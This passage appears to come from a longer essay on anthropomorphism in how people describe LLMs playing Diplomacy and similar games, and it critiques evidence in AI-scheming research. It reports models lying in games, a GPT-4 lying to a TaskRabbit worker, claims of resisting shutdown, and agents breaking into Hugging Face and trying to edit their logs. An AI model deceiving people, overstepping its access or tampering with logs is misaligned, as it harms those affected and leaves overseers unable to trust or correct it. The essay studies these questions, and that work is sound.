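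A gap like this can arise without the model concealing anything. A questionnaire and a market are different situations, and training that changes how a model answers questions about honesty may not change how it responds to a supplier. People's descriptions of themselves are also imperfect guides to their behavior, which was part of Mischel's criticism.

Self-descriptions could still be useful if they rank models correctly. Researchers could ask each model how often it would break a truce, then run the Arena and compare the predicted ranking with the actual one. Three models would not be enough, because random answers would produce the correct ranking one time in six. With five models, that falls to one in 120.

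## How observers read personality into transcripts, and how they can err the other way

A model's description of its own character poorly predicts how it plays. Observers also describe models' characters, often from a handful of messages, and people easily see character even in things that plainly have none.

### Triangles and assigned essays

In 1944, the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 students a short film in which two triangles and a disc moved around a rectangle with a flap that opened like a door. When asked to write down what happened, only one student described the film almost entirely in geometric terms. The others usually told a story of pursuit, fighting and escape, often with the large triangle as a bully.

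The students saw a real pattern. The large triangle kept striking the small one, and a viewer who thought of it as a bully could have guessed its next move fairly well. But the triangle had no motives, and the viewer could not have used the label to predict how it would move in a different film.

People tend to explain others' conduct by character and give too little weight to the situation, a tendency psychologists call correspondence bias. Edward Jones and Victor Harris (1967) had students read an essay for or against Fidel Castro's Cuba and estimate the writer's real opinion on a scale from 10 to 70 (most favourable). When the students believed that the writer had chosen which side to take, their average estimates were 59.6 for supportive essays and 17.4 for critical ones. When they believed that the writer had no choice, the averages were still 44.1 and 22.9. This gap was half as large,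 but an assigned essay should reveal little about its writer's opinion.

Medical Xpress (2018) reported that correspondence bias replicated reliably in Many Labs 2, a project that repeated 28 psychology findings, each in more than 60 laboratories. Only half of the findings replicated.

A Diplomacy prompt is much like an essay assignment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the prompt "Expand aggressively" leads a belligerent model to make threats in 90% of games and a mild one in 60%. An observer who starts out thinking the two equally likely and then sees a threat should put the probability that the model is belligerent at 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6), or 60%. Someone who hasn't seen the prompt might assume rates of 50% and 5%, which would give 0.5/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 91%. Jones and Harris's students knew about the assignment, but people who read R1's threat in a news article usually know nothing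 about R1's prompt.

Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed a three-factor theory of anthropomorphism in 2007. They argued that people ascribe human traits to non-humans more readily when knowledge about humans comes easily to mind, when they want to explain or predict something, and when they lack human company. Diplomacy meets the first two conditions. A model that writes as a tsar brings human rulers to mind, and secret orders make people want to predict what it will do. Loneliness probably matters less for spectators of a game than for people who confide in a chatbot. The theory explains why observers readily describe a model in human terms, but those descriptions can still be accurate.

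Language is an unusually strong cue that a mind is present. *LLMorphism* (2026) suggests that we use a rule of thumb that fluent, responsive language comes from a mind, because until recently only people could hold an open-ended conversation. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, compare this to seeing faces in clouds and call it "linguistic pareidolia", but they add that the tendency does not make every psychological description of an AI system wrong.

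### Experiments with chatbots

In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026), Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues studied more than 2,000 interactions between 115 people and chatbots that varied in warmth, competence and empathy. Warmth and an apparent understanding of the user's feelings predicted how human a chatbot seemed, but competence did not. All three predicted trust.

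If readers of game transcripts respond the same way, they will find a friendly model more trustworthy whether or not it keeps its promises. Claude Opus 4's reputation as a pacifist could come partly from its tone as well as its moves.

What people hear about language models also affects the mental capacities they attribute to them. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2025), 470 adults without expertise in AI either watched a video of about five minutes that presented models as machines, tools or companions, or watched no video. They then rated how far models possess 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions or feeling tired. Those who saw the companion video gave higher ratings than the other groups, and the result held in a second study of 604 people nine months later. In the second study, the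 machine video also made people less likely to rely on answers that contradicted themselves.

Changing only the wording seems to do much less. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, surveyed 815 people in the United States before and after they read several pages about AI. Some read that nobody fully understands how models "think and make the decisions they do", while others read that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". This difference in wording had little or no immediate effect on their views about matters such as responsibility for harm and loss of human control. A separate text about the dangers of AI did change people's views, so the survey could detect a shift.

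These results are consistent if the message affects people more than the choice of verbs. The companion video's message was that models can be social partners, whereas Hou and colleagues changed the language of each passage but kept its substance. Replacing "o3 lied" with "o3 produced a false statement" may therefore have little effect on readers if the article is still about a machine that manipulates its allies.

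Neither experiment tested labels for individual models. Researchers could do so by giving people the same Diplomacy transcript labelled "pacifist", labelled "schemer" or unlabelled, and asking them to predict the player's next orders. If people made worse predictions with a label than without one, the labels would be misleading them.

### How a transcript becomes a character

The games also give the models human names and roles. In the Clocktower games, the players had names such as Jules and Harper. Jules and the evil player who called for Jules's execution were copies of the same model, but a reader may think that one person has turned on another. In Diplomacy, the countries have rulers, so o3 wrote to a sultan as Tsar Nicholas.

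The harness then prompts the models to write private diaries. These are in the first person and read like overheard thoughts, so readers can easily forget that the software requested them.

Quoting only the most striking lines makes a model's character seem more vivid. Suppose that every model, however mild, has a 1 in 500 chance of writing a line as menacing as R1's in any given message. The chance of finding at least one such line in 1,000 messages is 1 − (499/500)^1000, or about 86%. Given a long enough transcript, someone compiling highlights would usually find a line that makes the model look villainous. Nobody has published how often R1 writes such lines, so its famous threat could be typical or exceptional.

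Researchers and organisers also supply words that suggest human motives or character. Every opened its launch text by asking "Would o3 betray Claude?", which invites readers to look for betrayal before they see any moves. The promise tracker gives its judge "opportunism" as a possible reason for a broken promise, and the So Long Sucker developer counted the word "Obviously" as gaslighting. Payne used more colourful labels, including "madman" and "Jekyll and Hyde".

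Journalists can add their own interpretation. QwQ-32b wrote 300-word messages and was eliminated early, which Lacort and Alfaro described as "analysis paralysis". But a long message is not evidence of indecision. QwQ could have chosen its orders immediately and then described them at length, and it could have lost for reasons unrelated to its messages.

### One sentence at three levels

A description of a model can report an event, a tendency or a trait. Each is a larger claim than the one before and needs more evidence.

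| Level | Sentence | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Playing France, Kimi-K2 offered Italy peace in the fall of 1906 and invaded it in the spring of 1908. | The messages and orders from that game |
| Tendency | Playing France in eight games, Kimi-K2 broke about 30% of its promises of neutrality. | Every such promise in those games, and a reliable way to judge whether Kimi-K2 kept it |
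| Trait | Kimi-K2 is treacherous. | Successful predictions about new games, with other countries, opponents and prompts, and a comparison with other models in the same positions |

Even the first sentence would mean something different if "betrayed" replaced "invaded", because "betrayed" suggests that Kimi-K2 knowingly broke Italy's trust. The second sentence is only as reliable as the promise tracker's judge.

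Kimi-K2's surrender to o3, when it played Turkey, is already a counterexample to the third sentence. Both games might fit a conditional trait, in which Kimi-K2 bullies weak neighbours and gives in to forceful ones. But that description comes from the same two games, so it still has to be tested on others.

### What happened to the talking apes

Researchers have inferred traits from events before, in studies of apes. In the 1960s, Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a young chimpanzee, Washoe, and taught her sign language. She learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Francine Patterson reported that her gorilla, Koko, knew more than 1,000 signs and invented combinations for new objects.

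The psychologist Herbert Terrace hoped for similar results from a chimpanzee he named Nim Chimpsky. But Terrace recorded and counted Nim's signs instead of noting the most impressive ones. He found that the trainers had been cueing Nim without realising it. One of Nim's "sentences" was 16 signs long and consisted entirely of repeated requests for an orange. Nim may simply have learned that more signing brought the treat sooner.

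Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, argue that research on AI scheming is repeating these mistakes. They use "scheming" to mean that an AI system covertly and strategically pursues misaligned goals, roughly goals that people did not intend or would object to. Their paper, from the UK AI Security Institute, makes four charges:

- Much of the evidence is anecdotal.
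- Many studies have no hypothesis or control condition.
- Researchers lack a clear theory of what would count as scheming.
- They describe models in mentalistic language, such as "understand" and "willing", that their findings do not support.

In one popular anecdote, GPT-4 hired a worker through TaskRabbit, a marketplace for odd jobs, and lied to him to get past a test that keeps out bots. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model. A study of cheating at chess defined hacks to include unexpected moves, which might just have been bad ones.

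Summerfield and colleagues also object to sinister cover stories in experiments. A model told both to finish its task and to shut down may waver between the two, and researchers may report that it resists being turned off. They suggest giving a model a similar conflict over which of two desserts to recommend. If it wavers just as much, the original result may reflect confusion over conflicting instructions rather than a wish to survive.

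Summerfield and colleagues do not say that models cannot scheme. They want better evidence because they take the danger seriously.

### Replies to the critique

One reply in defense of anecdotes is that a single documented lie refutes the claim that a model never lies, and an intricate enough deception can show what a model is capable of. Summerfield and colleagues accept that anecdotes can reveal a risk, but they compare a single case to a tennis player who calls a good serve out. The player may be a cheat or may have misjudged one ball, and observers would need to watch more matches to find out which.

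Another reply defends mentalistic language on the grounds that deception, under the narrower definition, involves belief and intention, so a study of it can hardly avoid those words. Summerfield and colleagues answer that researchers should show the model had the truth available before calling a false statement deceptive. That is reasonable, and the probes and edited diaries discussed earlier are attempts to get such evidence.

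Summerfield and colleagues also compare a model to an actor, whose performance as a gangster does not predict how he behaves offstage. Critics of their paper answer that if a model plays characters, it makes sense to describe what those characters believe and want. The character also matters in practice because users interact with it. The actor comparison is a good reason not to assume that conduct in a game will carry over to other settings, but a lie told in character can still do harm.

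Later work has accepted some of the criticism. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) acknowledges that many experiments are unrealistic, lack hypotheses and confuse what a model can do with what it tends to do, but still considers the behaviour concerning. *SchemeArena* (2026) tests separately whether agents scheme of their own accord, whether they can scheme with guidance, and whether scheming in their written reasoning leads to action.

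### Which charges apply to the games

The launch of AI Diplomacy can fairly be criticized for relying on anecdotes, because it offered labels without counts. The later paper by Duffy and colleagues counts promises and orders, so the criticism doesn't apply to it.

Game studies differ most in their controls. Taylor and Bergen compared a game where lying raised a player's score to one where every outcome scored zero, and Casey and colleagues changed what the other agents in Four Bridges knew. The promise tracker has no comparable baseline.

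Even when models deceive at a high rate, a control is needed to tell whether the game is producing the behavior. In one game in *Scheming Ability in LLM-to-LLM Strategic Interactions* (2025), every model chose deception over confession 100% of the time, which the paper takes as evidence of a significant propensity to scheme. But when all the models do the same thing, the game may be the cause. A version in which confession scored as well as deception would show whether the models still preferred to deceive.

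The games also contain cues like the trainers'. After each round of talks, the Diplomacy harness prompts a model to record its agreements and "whether you intend to fulfil them", which implies that breaking an agreement is an option. This wording may have little effect on a model that already learned about Diplomacy in training, but nobody has published a test. Researchers could delete those words and see whether models break promises less often.

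Scheming requires a misaligned goal, but a model that lies in Diplomacy is usually pursuing the goal its prompt assigned, so it may be deceiving its neighbours without scheming in this sense. Someone who reads that o3 is a "schemer" could easily conclude that it works against its users, which a Diplomacy game cannot show.

### Testing "only parameter optimization"

Summerfield and colleagues ask for better evidence. Lacort and Alfaro go further, claiming that people see betrayal where there is "only parameter optimization." Taken literally, this claim is false, because a model's parameters stay fixed during a game.

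Even if training produced a model's deceptive conduct, there may still be a strategy to explain. Natural selection shaped the human brain, and people still plan. DeepMind's Learned Deviator got its thresholds for breaking contracts from optimisation, but its well-timed breaches were a strategy because they depended on the payoffs and on its victims' ability to retaliate.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described three ways to predict what the same system will do. From what he called the physical stance, you predict its behavior from its physical make-up. From the design stance, you predict it from what the system is built to do. From the intentional stance, you treat the system as having beliefs and goals and work out what it would be rational for it to do. A chess program, for example, is usually easier to predict by supposing that it wants to protect its queen than by following the electricity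 through its chips, though the two explanations are compatible.

To be justified, the intentional stance has to predict behavior better than simpler descriptions do. In Diplomacy, it sometimes would not. Under the original prompt, Mistral-Small mostly ordered its units to hold, so always predicting "hold" would be right more often than not, and assuming that the model wanted to conquer Europe might well give worse forecasts. By contrast, the payoffs helped to predict when Taylor and Bergen's models would misstate their choices. The word "only" may therefore be fair for one model in one game and wrong for another.

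In Clocktower, GPT-6 Astra planned to sacrifice a teammate and kept the plan secret from the good players. That was a hidden agenda, whether or not anything in the model resembles a human wish, and it contradicts Lacort and Alfaro's further claim that AI "has no hidden agenda".

### Objections to Dennett

Useful predictions do not prove that a system has beliefs. Freire and colleagues treat the intentional stance as a practical strategy that implies nothing about a system's real nature, and argue that claims of genuine intentionality need separate evidence. Dennett himself went further, holding that being a believer simply means being a system whose behaviour the intentional stance reliably predicts.

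Critics find Dennett's view too generous. A thermostat behaves as if it believed the room was cold and wanted to warm it, and Dennett was willing to grant it very minimal beliefs. In 1981, Ned Block offered a harder case by imagining a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation of a certain length and looks up the next one. Block argued that the machine would seem intelligent but have no intelligence of its own. Nobody could build so large a table, but if Block is right, what happens inside a system matters as well as what it does. Internal evidence from probes and steering would then bear directly on whether a model has beliefs or intelligence.

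With language models, it is also unclear what to attribute the goals to. If a model plays Turkey, the intentional stance could apply to the sultan, to the Assistant playing him, or to the model that produces both. The choice can change the prediction. The sultan might prefer an honourable defeat, while an Assistant instructed to win would keep fighting.

None of these objections justifies the word "only". They concern whether a model truly believes and wants things. A neighbour deciding whether to guard Munich can leave that question open, but needs to know whether France attacks more often when Munich is empty.

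### How people deny too much

Fear of anthropomorphism has also misled scientists. Asterisk's *Are We Smart Enough to Know How Smart AIs Are?* recounts how behaviourists studied animals pressing levers for food, while naturalists attributed complex behaviour in the wild to instinct. Neither group explained animal behaviour in terms of beliefs or intentions. Researchers later found sophisticated cognition in apes, crows, octopuses and even honeybees.

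In the 1990s, the primatologist Frans de Waal coined the word "anthropodenial" for rejecting in advance any human-like explanation of animal behaviour. In *The Mimicry Trap*, Gilestro gives an example from bumblebees. Researchers let bees watch another bee roll a ball to a target for a reward. The watching bees then rolled whichever ball was closest, rather than the more distant one the demonstrator had moved, so they were not just copying what they had seen.

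Gilestro thinks people dismiss language models in a similar way, and he sets out tests for spotting it. The most useful one here is to ask what evidence would change the sceptic's mind. Lacort and Alfaro don't say what would change theirs. They can attribute the lying to optimisation if a model lies more when it benefits, and to a pattern from its training data if it lies regardless. Their claim fits every possible result, so playing more games cannot test it.

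The same test applies to people on the other side. Someone convinced that o3 is a master manipulator can treat its broken promises as treachery and its kept ones as a way to win trust, so they should have to say in advance how o3 would play if they were wrong.

De Waal's argument about animals applies less well to language models. He argued that when two related species act alike in similar circumstances, the simplest explanation is that they have similar motives. People and chimpanzees share ancestors and much of their anatomy, but a language model shares neither with us. Its developers trained it to produce text like ours, so it could write like an angry tsar without having anything like anger. The risk of anthropodenial, or wrongly dismissing humanlike traits, is a reason to examine the evidence about models, but it isn't evidence that they resemble us.

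Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe two ways of holding models to human standards without good reason. The first, "auxiliary oversight", is assuming that a model that fails a test must lack the ability being tested. For example, when models did badly on letter puzzles that used a shuffled alphabet, some researchers concluded that the models could not reason by analogy. Others replied that the puzzles required counting, which the models did poorly.

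This mistake is easy to make in Diplomacy, because a player needs correct orders as well as a plan. If a model plans to attack a neighbour but names the wrong province in its order, its unit stays in place. An observer could conclude that the model cannot plan, or that it held back out of loyalty.

The other bias they describe, "mechanistic chauvinism", is to assume that an ability is not genuine if it works differently from ours. A network can add if its method works for sums in general, even if the method is unfamiliar to us, but not if it has only memorised a list of sums. For betrayal, the equivalent test is whether a model still chooses good moments to break its promises when it faces positions unlike any it has encountered before.

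Millière and Rathkopf argue that a model need not work as people do to have an ability, though they agree that human abilities are a sensible place to start looking. People are the only undisputed case of a mind that works with language. Their argument concerns what models can do, and a model that is fully able to deceive may still seldom do it.

### Acting on a label

Calling a model a pacifist can lead people to trust it too much. Suppose Claude Opus 4 played six games in June 2025 and betrayed nobody. If its true rate were one betrayal or more in 39% of games, it would still have about a 5% chance of betraying nobody in six games (0.61^6 ≈ 0.05). Now suppose losing a supply centre is ten times as bad for a neighbour as keeping a unit at home to guard it. The neighbour should keep the guard unless the chance of an attack is below 10%, and ruling out a 10% rate with the same confidence would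 take 29 games without a betrayal. Those games would also have to be played by the same version of Claude under similar conditions.

Distrust of a model with a reputation for scheming can be just as poorly founded. A company that avoided o3 because of that reputation might choose Kimi-K2, which had no such reputation but broke about half of its promises by the tracker's count. Nobody has published the same count for o3, so the company could not know which model was more reliable.

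*‘Oh my god!’: 1,206 AIs built their own secret chatroom* (Santos Paulo, 2026), an article for BBC Science Focus, shows how easily exaggeration and dismissal can appear together. It describes an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a security test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to edit their activity logs. Santos Paulo concludes that AI agents "would stop at nothing" to reach their goals. But by her own figures, about 700 of the 1,206 agents took part in the break-in, so some 500 did not.

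Later in the article, Peta Masters, who researches deception and AI at King's College London, warns that AI "doesn't know anything" and works on statistical probabilities. Yet she also says a model may mislead a user because it "knows that it needs to please you". The slip is understandable, since such conduct is hard to explain without words like "know". But people who hear only that the model knows nothing may dismiss the break-in as a statistical accident, even though the model's reliance on statistics is a reason to expect harmful conduct to recur under similar conditions. If agents repeatedly alter their logs in tests, a company should store the logs where the agents cannot reach them, whatever it believes about their minds.
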